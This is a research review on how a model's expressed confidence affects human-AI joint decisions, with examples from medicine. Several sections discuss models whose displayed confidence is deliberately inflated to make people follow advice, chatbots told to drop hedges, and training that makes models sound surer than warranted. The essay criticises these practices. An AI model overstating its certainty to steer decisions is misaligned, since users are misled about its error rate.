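Human-alignment helps a person use the information in a model's confidence, but it doesn't ensure that the confidence gives them any new information. Suppose half of all scans are clear and half are hard. A radiologist classifies 95% of the clear ones correctly but can only guess at the hard ones, getting 50% right, for an overall accuracy of 72.5%. A model classifies 80% of both kinds correctly, and its errors are unrelated to the radiologist's. If the radiologist decides the clear scans and follows the model on the hard ones, their accuracy rises to 87.5%, and this improvement over either alone is called complementarity.

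Now suppose the model has instead learned to reproduce the radiologist's probabilities exactly. It gives 50% for every hard scan and repeats what the radiologist already thinks about the clear ones. The uncertainty match and the alignment are both perfect, but the pair's accuracy is back to 72.5%.

Real models fall between these extremes. Steyvers and colleagues derived a formula for the accuracy of a pair whose judgements are combined in the best possible way. Each party has a noisy score for each label, and the noise in the two parties' scores has a correlation of ρ. With two labels, let a be the average lead of the correct label over the other, in standard deviations of the noise. A lead of 0.84 gives an accuracy of 80%. The pair then performs like a single judge with a lead of

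a_pair = √[(a_H² + a_M² − 2ρ a_H a_M) / (1 − ρ²)]

where H is the person and M the model.

| Correlation | Person 80%, model 80% | Person 80%, model 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.3% | 81.0% |
| 0.4 | 84.3% | 80.1% |
| 0.7 | 81.9% | 83.2% |

When Steyvers and colleagues fitted their model to people and image networks classifying distorted photographs, the correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network and about 0.7 between two people. For equally accurate partners, raising the network's correlation with a person from 0.4 to 0.7 would therefore reduce the gain from adding the network from 4.3 points to 1.9. They conclude that advice should be as independent of human judgement as possible, and note the contrast with research that tries to make models mimic people.

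That is a strong argument against copying people completely, but it is less clear how far it applies to training on soft labels. Such training may raise the correlation only slightly, and the pair could still perform better if it also makes the model more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues did not test this. They also define complementarity more strictly than usual, requiring a person and a network together to outperform both two people and two networks. Complementarity in this sense occurred only when the person and the network were similarly accurate.

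A less accurate partner can still improve a joint decision. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, had neuroscientists and three Llama 2 language models choose which of two abstracts reported a study's real results. The models were more accurate than the people, and the items that were difficult for the models differed from those that were difficult for people. Adding a person's judgement, weighted by confidence, improved every combination of models. Without the confidence ratings, the benefit was no longer reliable.

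This makes sense for a choice between two answers, because when two parties disagree, exactly one is right, and picking between them at random gives only the average of their accuracies. Doing better requires some indication of which one is right. Yáñez and colleagues avoided the strongest models because people cannot improve on a model that is never wrong. Models have improved greatly since then, so people probably have less to add on tasks like this one.

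*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that, on a range of forecasting tests, current models' errors don't naturally differ enough from people's to guarantee a gain. Prompts intended to make the models err in different places had limited effect.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, go further, claiming that above a certain correlation between errors, no way of combining answers and confidence can produce a gain. They put the limit at 0.8 for two partners who are each 80% accurate. But their general formula gives 3.2 in this case, although a correlation cannot exceed 1, and they say the formula is exact only when accuracy is near chance.

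A simple calculation also shows that such a limit does not hold as a general rule. If two partners are each 80% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, both are wrong 0.2² + 0.9 × 0.16 = 18.4% of the time and they disagree 3.2% of the time. If the correct partner is always the more confident one when they disagree, using the more confident partner's answer makes the pair right 81.6% of the time. Equally accurate partners also gain at any correlation below 1 in Steyvers and colleagues' model.

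Guo, Wu and Yiu's data are better evidence for a gradual effect. Among 4,000 pairings of people and networks on the ImageNet-16H photographs, the pairs below their limit gained 4.2 points on average. Those above it gained 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

### Counting the same evidence twice

These calculations assume that someone combines the two opinions correctly. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, study people who treat a model's advice as independent of their own evidence when it isn't. A radiologist who suspects cancer because of a shadow might take a model's matching prediction as confirmation, although the model was responding to the same shadow.

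In their framework, a person estimates a quantity, such as the size of a tumour, from background knowledge, their own evidence and the model's estimate. The precision of each source, τ, is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The overlap, λ, is the share of the model's evidence that the person already has. Someone who ignores the overlap has an average squared error of

1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

where τ_A is the model's precision and T is the sum of all three precisions. The table gives the errors when background knowledge and the person's evidence each have a precision of 1 and the model's has a precision of 0.5.

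| Average squared error | 20% overlap | 80% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Model alone, with background knowledge | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Person who allows for the overlap | 0.430 | 0.493 |
| Person who ignores the overlap | 0.432 | 0.528 |

Ignoring a small overlap does almost no harm, but ignoring a large one leads the person to worse decisions than they would have made without the advice, even though the advice contains some new information.

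Amin and colleagues prove that advice always helps such a person if the overlap is below one half. Above that, it helps only if the model is precise enough to make up for the double counting. In the example, a model with 80% overlap would need a precision above 1.2, but at that precision the model would do better alone. Real people probably allow for some of the overlap, so the harm should usually be smaller than calculated here.

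Amin and colleagues recommend training models to predict what people miss. Training on human votes could do the opposite if it leads a model to rely on the features people notice, though their analysis doesn't cover soft labels.

Multicalibration carries a similar risk, because the repaired probability already takes the person's confidence into account. For the fourth kind of scan in the first example, the radiologist's confidence is high, say 60%, and the repaired model gives 40%. A radiologist who treats the two figures as independent would multiply the odds, 1.5 × 0.67 = 1, and conclude that the chance is 50%. If they then guessed at random, they would be right on 50% of these scans, instead of the 60% they would get by following the model, and their overall accuracy would fall from 80% to 77.5%. The display should therefore include a note that the model's figure already takes the radiologist's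 opinion into account.

### When alignment and independence conflict

Steyvers and colleagues' formula also determines when a model can be both aligned and independent. The best combination multiplies the person's score by a_H − ρa_M and the model's by a_M − ρa_H, up to a common factor. The pair is human-aligned if neither weight is negative, which requires the correlation ρ to be no higher than the weaker party's lead divided by the stronger party's. Steyvers and colleagues show that any increase in correlation below this ratio makes the pair less accurate. In that range, developers can make a model more independent without losing alignment.

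For equally accurate partners the ratio is 1, so alignment holds at any correlation. For a person who is 80% accurate and a model that is 60% accurate, the ratio is 0.30. If the correlation is 0.7, the best combination gives the model's score a negative weight, because the score mostly reflects misleading features that also affect the person. This is why the right-hand column of the accuracy table rises again, to 83.2%.

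A computer could combine the scores in this way, but doing so means trusting the model less as its confidence rises, which a monotone rule does not allow. A person following such a rule can do no better than ignore the model and stay at 80%. With an uncorrelated model of the same accuracy, they could reach 81.0%. The correlated model is therefore better only if software makes the final decision.

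Making a model copy a person's uncertainty can also produce alignment if the person's confidence is sound. But copying pushes the correlation towards 1, where an equally accurate partner adds nothing. Multicalibration uses recorded outcomes instead, so a model can remain confident about scans that the radiologist is unsure about.

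## Experiments with people who are told how sure a model is

The theorems about joint decisions assume that a person responds sensibly to a model's confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested how much human-alignment matters with real people, in an online card game with 703 players. In each of 24 rounds, the computer picked one card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The player saw 21 of the cards, guessed the colour of the picked card and gave their confidence that it was red. The game then showed a model's probability of red, and the player could change both answers. A correct final guess earned a point, worth £0.12, and a wrong one lost a point.

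The model was calibrated by design. Each probability was paired with two piles of cards, one with more red cards than the probability implied and the other with fewer by the same amount, so the errors cancelled out.

### How the cards changed the alignment

The researchers varied the alignment by changing which cards the players saw. One group saw a random sample. For the other two groups, the game gave one colour four times the odds of the other, to push the share of red cards away from the model's probability in one group and towards it in the other. The table shows the rough effect when the model's probability is 62% and the two piles are 69% and 54% red.

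| How the game chose the 21 cards | Red cards shown from the 69% pile | Red cards shown from the 54% pile |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 69% | 54% |
| Pushed away from the model's figure | 88% | 27% |
| Pushed towards the model's figure | 43% | 79% |

Pushing the cards towards the model's figure worsened the alignment because the push was so strong that it overshot. In the bottom row, the pile with more red cards looks as if it has fewer. Players who saw the model's 62% were therefore more confident of red when red was less likely, which violates human-alignment. The maximum alignment error was 0.20 in this group, compared with 0.06 for random cards and 0.10 for cards pushed away from the model's figure.

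Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measured how often the final guess was the colour that made up most of the pile. When the first guess was wrong, players in both of the better-aligned groups ended up with the right colour at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the worst-aligned group. Calibration doesn't explain the difference, because the model's measured calibration error was lower in the worst-aligned group (0.036) than in the other two (0.055 and 0.090).

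The theorem about monotone rules doesn't explain the worst-aligned group's poorer results either. The theorem limits how well a sensible player can do, but that limit was almost the same in every group, and players in the worst-aligned group fell further below it.

Part of the reason may be that the model could more reliably correct players' mistakes in one of the other groups. In that group, the cards were pushed away from the model's figure, and whenever they made the wrong colour look more common, the model's figure favoured the right one. In the worst-aligned group, the model could confirm the mistake. If the pile was 54% red and the model gave 46%, players saw only about 27% red cards, so both they and the model favoured black. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the group with random cards, where misleading cards came up only by chance, also had an advantage of at least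 15 points.

A fourth group saw the same kind of cards as the worst-aligned group, but the researchers had corrected the model's figures by multicalibration. This lowered the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12. Players chose the right colour only about 2 percentage points more often, and the evidence for a gain was strong only in rounds where their first guess was right.

The experiment tested multicalibration under favourable conditions. The method used about 6,200 earlier rounds, and the researchers knew the exact share of red cards in each pile, whereas a hospital learns only whether each growth was malignant. The researchers expect a larger gain from more data or finer bins. For now, the experiment gives stronger evidence that poor alignment does harm than that multicalibration is a practical way to fix it.

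### How a model's confidence changes a person's

Multicalibration groups past cases by the person's confidence, so it works only while "high confidence" keeps the same meaning. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found signs that this meaning may change. They asked 270 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, based on facts such as age and occupation. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with a model, then 40 alone again. They gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the model's. The model was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was 80.4%.

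During the middle stage, the gap between people's average confidence and the model's shrank by 0.42 standard deviations. In the last stage, without the model, it was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. It made no significant difference whether the model gave advice, shared the decision or made it while the person watched, but feedback did matter. Among people who were told after each question whether they had been right, the gap was not significantly smaller in the last stage than in the first.

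This drift is in average confidence, so it doesn't mean that a person's uncertainty matches the model's. A person's confidence could come to average 80% without the person being unsure about any of the same cases as the model.

This drift towards the model's confidence also made most people's calibration worse. Their accuracy without help stayed at about 64%, and in the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were more confident than they were accurate but less confident than the model. If someone who is right 64% of the time goes from 72% confidence to 78%, their confidence moves closer to the model's but further from their own accuracy. The correlation between people's accuracy and their confidence was only 0.17 at the start, and it fell to 0.06 and then 0.03. The drift can help people whose confidence is higher than both the model's confidence and their own accuracy, but there were only 25 of them.

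The study had no group that did the middle stage without a model, so some of the rise in confidence could come from practice. Li and colleagues reply that people who began more confident than the model often became less confident. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people with unusually high ratings in one stage tend to have lower ones in the next anyway.

They also report that people with poorer calibration made less accurate final decisions when the model advised them (a correlation of −0.22), and they attribute this to the poorer calibration. But if nearly everyone is about 80% confident, the people with the poorest calibration are mostly those with the lowest accuracy, who would make worse decisions anyway.

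In the group that received advice, people's confidence was even closer to the model's in their final decisions than in their first answers, with an average gap of 3.0 percentage points compared with 7.9. This is mostly sensible, because their final decisions agreed with the model 88% of the time, and someone who follows a model that is right 80% of the time should be about 80% confident. It becomes a problem when they carry that confidence into decisions they make alone.

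### Advice that overstates its confidence

If people respond imperfectly to a model's actual probabilities, a developer could distort the probabilities to get better decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tried this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, using questions about paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes. Participants marked their answer on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale and could then move their mark. In a first round of data collection, they moved it only about half the time.

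The researchers trained a small neural network on these responses to predict how people react to advice. They then used it to choose a formula for exaggerating the advice:

displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(α|A| + β))

Here A is the natural logarithm of the original odds. With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the original confidence. With α = 1 and β = 1, 60% confidence is displayed as 80%, 90% is displayed as 96%, and no displayed confidence is below 73%. The favoured answer never changes. The fitted formula had a large β, which suggests that people tend to ignore advice with confidence close to 50%.

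In the main test, 50 people in the United States did each task and received either honest or exaggerated advice at random. Exaggeration raised final accuracy across the tasks, most for paintings and cities, where the advice was best. In a repeat with people in the United Kingdom, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

The gains depend on the adviser being more accurate than the person. The advice was right on 78–90% of the questions, while people in the first round of data were right on 64–73% before seeing any. If a person is right 65% of the time and an adviser 85% of the time, with unrelated errors and two possible answers, they disagree on about 40% of questions, and the adviser is right in three quarters of those cases. If the person switches to the adviser's answer in 40% of disagreements, their final accuracy is 73%. If exaggeration raises that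 share to 60%, their accuracy is 77%. If the two accuracies were swapped, the same exaggeration would lower the person's final accuracy from 77% to 73%.

The exaggerated figures also give users a false idea of how often the model is wrong. If the display turns 60% into 80%, users will expect 20 errors in 100 such answers and get 40. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that this can mislead people and say their methods are not currently suitable for practical use. Participants received no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to notice the exaggeration. People who use a system every day could learn to discount its confidence, and the developer would then have to exaggerate more.

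A confidence figure distorted for one decision is also wrong for other decisions. For example, a doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above 20% needs the actual chance, not a figure chosen to make people follow advice when they choose between two options. An honest alternative would be to tell people how often they and the model have each been right. Participants knew that the advice was about 80% accurate, but not how accurate they were themselves.

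### What readers infer from a model's explanation

Chatbots usually express confidence in words. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people read language models' answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They never saw the models' own probabilities. The researchers scored how well people's estimates and the models' probabilities each separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

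| Model | Type of question | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached the readers. Readers also thought the models were more accurate than they were. The experiment probably exaggerates this overestimate, because the researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence. This over-represented hard questions, and readers couldn't know that the models got only 50–63% right. But it doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

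In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with wording such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanations. Readers were more confident when the wording was more confident. They were also more confident with long explanations than with short ones, and least confident with no explanation. But the extra text didn't help them spot errors. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", a difference too small to be meaningful.

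One explanation Steyvers and colleagues suggest is that developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people prefer long, detailed ones. If so, training on human judgements makes models sound surer than they should.

The researchers then simulated a system that matches its wording to the model's probability. They kept only the responses worded as "not sure" when the probability was low or "sure" when it was high. With these responses, readers' estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

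Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however. They gave the same answer as the model in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

### How people respond to particular phrases

Phrases that seem similar can have quite different effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people in a simulated trivia task relied on an answer after different opening words.

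| Opening words | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely" | 84% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I know it's" | 100% |

These figures measure how often people relied on an answer, not what probability they attached to each phrase. Everyone might rely on a "most likely" answer even if they all took the phrase to mean 75%. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance. But people clearly treated "most likely" much more like "I am sure" than like "I would guess". If a model used "most likely" for answers that are right 60% of the time, many readers would rely on them as if they were nearly certain.

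Who appears to be unsure may also matter. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, exactly half of which were right. In two of the groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems"). Everyone could search the internet.

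| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with impersonal hedges | AI with first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Agreement with the AI's answers | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | not asked | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |

People were significantly more accurate when the AI's answers included first-person hedges than when they had no hedges. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that was not significant, though accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of hedge. Even with first-person hedges, people did no better than those who had no AI and searched for answers themselves.

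Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random on right and wrong answers, so the hedges carried no information about which answers were right. They still helped, because people trusted a poor system too much and any reason for doubt reduced that trust. In the experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, people followed a good adviser too little, and overstating its certainty helped. Neither result shows that it is best to express confidence inaccurately. A general warning about the bad system, or a general recommendation of the good one, might have helped as much.

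Seeing first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" on some answers also seems to have made people more careful with all of them. People who saw these hedges were right on 75.7% of the questions where the answer had a hedge and 73.6% of those where it didn't, which is not a significant difference. Both figures are well above the 63.9% for people who saw no hedges.

The same group was less willing to use the system again. A company that measures success by how much people use its product therefore has a reason to avoid the wording that improved accuracy the most.

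### Showing where the doubt lies

A long answer can be reliable in one sentence and wrong in the next, so a single hedge may be too crude. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of showing uncertainty with showing none, again using difficult medical questions and answers that were right half the time. The 192 participants saw no uncertainty, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the argument, or red highlights on doubtful words. All read the same answers from GPT-4o mini, which is now an old model.

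Highlighting words, the most detailed display, made people agree with the model more often. The other two displays didn't change agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. Scores for each step also led people to search the internet less and open fewer links, apparently because they relied on the scores instead of checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

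The displays also differed in how they measured uncertainty, not only in their level of detail. The scores for whole answers and for steps came from asking the model how uncertain it was, while the highlights came from the probability of each word. For a word made of three pieces with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50%, the display takes the geometric mean, 71%, and shows an uncertainty of 29%. But a word can have a low probability because a synonym would fit equally well, such as "disease" for "illness", even when the model is certain of the medical fact. A false statement may also consist entirely of probable words. An answer with few highlights could then look safer than it is, which might explain why people agreed with the model more.

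The researchers wanted to reproduce how current methods behave, so they did not select answers with good uncertainty estimates. The experiment therefore tests those methods fairly, but it is poor evidence of how people would use accurate estimates.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Express uncertainty" among the rules in the February 2025 version. The rule is a guideline, a default that users or developers can override, according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). A company that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model could therefore instruct it to leave out hedges. Its customers would not know whether a plain statement reflects high confidence or that instruction.

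OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a revision of the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Such rules are goals that models may not meet. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the document a "north star" and presents tests of how closely models follow it.

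Anthropic's constitution, as published in January 2026, says its Claude models should be calibrated, acknowledging doubt where it is relevant and conveying no more or less confidence than they have.

### Three ways to make a model's doubt more human

Proposals that models should express doubt as people do combine three different ideas. Suppose a model answers "cat" for pictures that split people 60 to 40, and is right about 90% of them. It could report 60%, to match people's uncertainty about the pictures. It could say "I'm pretty sure it's a cat", as a person with the same degree of doubt might. Or it could choose whatever words lead readers to expect it to be right nine times out of ten.

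None of these experiments directly tests whether people make better decisions when a model is unsure where people are unsure. The card game varied human-alignment, which doesn't require a model to share people's doubts. Vodrahalli and colleagues come closest, because their "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants, so it was less confident on questions that people found hard or disagreed about. But the version with exaggerated confidence ranked the questions in the same order as the honest one, so comparing the two can't show whether that order was useful. A direct test would give people advice from two equally accurate models, one trained on hard labels and one on votes. It should also include questions without a right answer, such as whether an email is rude, because all of these experiments used questions that have one.

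The experiments give some support to using people's words for doubt. Readers understood the order of "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" without any training. But people's phrases are imprecise, since readers relied similarly on "most likely" and "I am sure", and a model that copies these phrases will also copy their ambiguity.

Words of doubt can also affect a model in ways they would not affect a person. In *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), GPT-3 got 42% of trivia questions right when the prompt included "I'm certain it's" and 56% when it included "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Current models may be less sensitive to such wording, but the result is a reason to test whether a model's hedges reflect its chance of being right.

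The experiments most support stating calibrated doubt in words that readers interpret correctly, though the support is stronger for its effect on people's judgement than on their decisions. Doing this requires data on how readers interpret phrases, not just on which phrases people use. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a dataset that could help. A language model wrote answers at five levels of confidence, from high confidence to declining to reply, and people then annotated the expressions. With such annotations, a developer could pick a phrase that readers take to mean 90% for answers that are right 90% of the time.

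Even perfect wording can't convey information the model doesn't have. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that models' confidence usually scores between 0.70 and 0.85 at separating right answers from wrong ones on realistic factual questions. Steyvers and colleagues' readers scored about 0.6 on the same measure. According to the paper, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. If confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, it would have to withhold about 46% of its right answers at a score of 0.85 and 67% at 0.80. This makes hedging attractive, because readers still see the hedged answers, but many of those answers will be right.

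*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that calibration should become a main goal of training and testing, partly because models working as agents repeatedly have to decide whether to act, gather evidence or ask for help. Those decisions depend directly on the model's own confidence, and much less on its choice between "likely" and "probably".

How much a well-chosen hedge helps depends on what the reader can do about a doubtful answer. Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the models' confidence, but their readers had little knowledge of their own to rely on. Kim and colleagues let people search the internet, but attached the hedges at random. Villavicencio and colleagues combined real uncertainty estimates with the chance to search and found no reliable gain in accuracy, but their estimates came from methods that often assign high confidence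 to wrong answers. An experiment that gives readers both well-calibrated hedges and a good way to check doubtful answers is still missing.

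## Evidence from medical use

A hospital can check a doubtful diagnosis by asking a second doctor, ordering a biopsy, or following the patient for years. Doctors often disagree. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, cite a study of 280 patients in which the final diagnosis exactly matched the referring doctor's in only 12% of cases and differed significantly in 21%. In another study they cite, radiologists looking for tuberculosis disagreed with their colleagues 25% of the time and with themselves 20% of the time.

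### Predicting which cases divide doctors

Raghu and colleagues trained models to pick out patients who would benefit from a second opinion. They used photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors grade from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease that can cause blindness. Patients graded 3 or higher need to see a specialist, and on more than 20% of the photographs, doctors disagreed about whether the patient had reached that threshold.

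The main measure of disagreement was the chance that two randomly drawn grades for the same photograph differ:

1 − Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of doctors who gave grade i. A 60/40 split scores 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48.

This score can be predicted by training a classifier on the doctors' grades and applying the formula to its output, or by training a model directly on the doctors' disagreement. Raghu and colleagues prove that the classifier overestimates disagreement when doctors have information that it lacks. Suppose two equally large groups of patients have identical-looking photographs, but their medical histories lead every doctor to give one group a 2 and the other a 3. A classifier given only the photographs assigns each grade a probability of 50%, for a score of 0.5. A model trained on disagreement predicts a score of 0, because doctors never disagree about any of these patients.

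On the eye photographs, direct prediction gave a randomly chosen high-disagreement photograph a higher score than a low-disagreement one 78.1% of the time, slightly more often than the better of two classifiers (76.6%). Direct prediction also did better on artificially blurred CIFAR-10 pictures (85.3% compared with 79.1%), where nothing was hidden, so hidden information may not explain its advantage.

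The researchers then used a smaller set of photographs, most with more than ten individual grades, to test whether the scores also predicted mistakes. Three doctors had discussed each photograph and agreed on a grade. The models ranked the photographs by how far individual grades strayed from this consensus. The direct models' rankings were about as accurate as one based on five doctors' grades, and the classifiers' rankings were about as accurate as one based on four. A hospital could therefore use such a model to decide where to spend its specialists' time.

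The consensus grade is still an opinion, since three doctors can share a mistake. The study also did not test whether second opinions improved patients' care. If each doctor has a 60% chance of correctly judging whether a difficult case needs a specialist, and their errors are independent, two doctors will agree 52% of the time, and 31% of those agreements will be wrong. In a difficult case, a discussion or another test may help more than one extra opinion.

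### Accuracy when the reference diagnosis is in doubt

Disagreement also affects how accurate a model appears to be. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) examined classifiers that use photographs to choose among 419 skin conditions. (*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites a later version, titled *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth*.) Several dermatologists had listed the possible diagnoses for each case, most likely first. The usual scoring method gives a diagnosis 1 point for each first place, ½ for each second place and ⅓ for each third, and treats the diagnosis with the most points as the right answer.

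Six dermatologists reviewed one growth that could have been a hemangioma (a harmless growth of blood vessels) or a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer). If tied diagnoses each count in full, hemangioma gets 3.5 points and melanoma 3.3. Hemangioma then becomes the "right answer", so a model that lists it among its top three diagnoses counts as correct even if it leaves out melanoma.

Stutz and colleagues instead treat the lists as limited evidence of which diagnosis is most plausible. They draw many sets of probabilities that fit the lists, then count how often a model's top three diagnoses include the leading one. A model that left out melanoma scored 70% on this growth under one statistical method and 52% under another, while a model that listed both conditions scored 100% and 99%.

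At least a quarter of all the cases had significant doubt about the leading diagnosis. By comparison, the researchers found only 178 doubtful photographs among the 10,000 in CIFAR-10H. (They give this as 0.2%, but it is 1.8%.) One skin classifier's accuracy varied by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable draws. A smaller difference between two classifiers can still be meaningful, because the same draw can raise or lower both scores. Their difference on each draw is a better guide than their separate ranges.

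Accuracy dropped much further when the classifiers had to name exactly the two or three leading diagnoses, and their ranking by accuracy changed. A hospital that shows doctors or patients a list of possible diagnoses should therefore test the whole list.

The method's corrected accuracy figure varies with how much the evaluator trusts the dermatologists. With complete trust, it matches the figure from ordinary scoring. The method mainly measures doubt about which diagnosis leads, not how divided dermatologists are. If 1,000 dermatologists split 600 to 400, there is little doubt about which diagnosis leads, so a model that lists only that diagnosis gets almost the maximum score.

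Two dermatologists informally reviewed some of the most doubtful cases. They blamed mistakes in only a few, and attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images. A biopsy or a conversation with the patient might settle such cases, but more votes would not.

### Corrections from unsure people

In some systems, a doctor judges particular features of a scan instead of the whole diagnosis. A concept-based model first estimates the probability of each feature, such as a lung lesion, then uses these probabilities to predict the diagnosis. If an estimate looks wrong, the doctor can replace it, and the model recalculates its prediction.

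In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the person correcting a model is unsure. Their study, which the University of Cambridge summarised, covered birds, digits and chest X-rays. For the X-rays, the model used 13 other labels to predict whether a scan was free of findings. The researchers simulated a doctor's corrections by making the labels in the dataset less certain. Even mild uncertainty made the corrections much less useful to a model trained only on labels treated as certain. Training with some uncertainty helped, but too much did harm.

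About 5% of the dataset's own labels are also marked "uncertain" in CheXpert. Treating "uncertain" as a probability of zero made corrections less useful than giving it a higher value, because the model could no longer tell a possible lesion from an absent one. Using the uncertain labels in training made little difference. Collins and colleagues warn that these labels may reflect problems in how the annotations were extracted, rather than a doctor's doubt. The X-ray results are therefore weak evidence about how radiologists would correct a model.

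For the birds, 89 people gave probabilities for features such as wing colour. They tended to overestimate the probability of likely features and underestimate that of unlikely ones, and some of their corrections turned a right answer into a wrong one. An older set of labels recorded only whether people were guessing, probably right or definitely right, and the model's accuracy could depend heavily on the number the researchers chose for "probably".

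Replacing the model's figure with a doctor's also discards the information in it. If a model gives a lesion a probability of 90% and a doctor enters 50% because the scan is hard to read, the replacement removes evidence without adding any. A safer system would combine the two figures, using a record of how reliable the model and the doctor have been.

### Learning from outcomes when to defer

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) uses such a record to choose between a model's decision and a clinician's. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, and published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. For each past case, CoDoC needs the model's score, the clinicians' decision and the result of a biopsy or tuberculosis test. It estimates how often the model and the clinicians are right at each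 score, and defers to the clinicians only at scores where they are right more often.

Suppose that at scores near 0.4, the model was right on 70% of past scans and clinicians on 85%. CoDoC would send new scans with similar scores to a clinician. If the figures near 0.6 were 65% for the model and 60% for clinicians, CoDoC would keep the model's decision, even though the model is often wrong. The full calculation also weighs missed disease against false alarms. CoDoC doesn't change the diagnostic model, which matters because regulations may require a hospital to use a model exactly as its maker supplied it.

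Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain, two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

| | Sensitivity (cancers flagged) | Specificity (healthy women cleared) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
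| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The setting in the last row is the more convincing success. It flagged about as many cancers as the readers did, with about a fifth fewer false alarms according to the table (25% according to the paper's summary). It also reduced human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7.

The other setting would have flagged about 14 more of the 414 cancers, but also raised roughly 250 more false alarms. The researchers describe its specificity as "non-inferior", but their test allowed a loss of up to five percentage points, which is a lot when most women screened are healthy.

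The researchers also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from Bangladesh, with five commercial systems that select people for a tuberculosis test. CoDoC improved three of them, raising specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points. For the other two, the researchers checked whether any deferral rule based on the model's score could have helped. They allowed up to ten separate score ranges for deferral and fitted the rule to the test data, but found almost no room for improvement. A hospital with enough recorded patient outcomes could run the same check before paying radiologists to review a model's uncertain cases.

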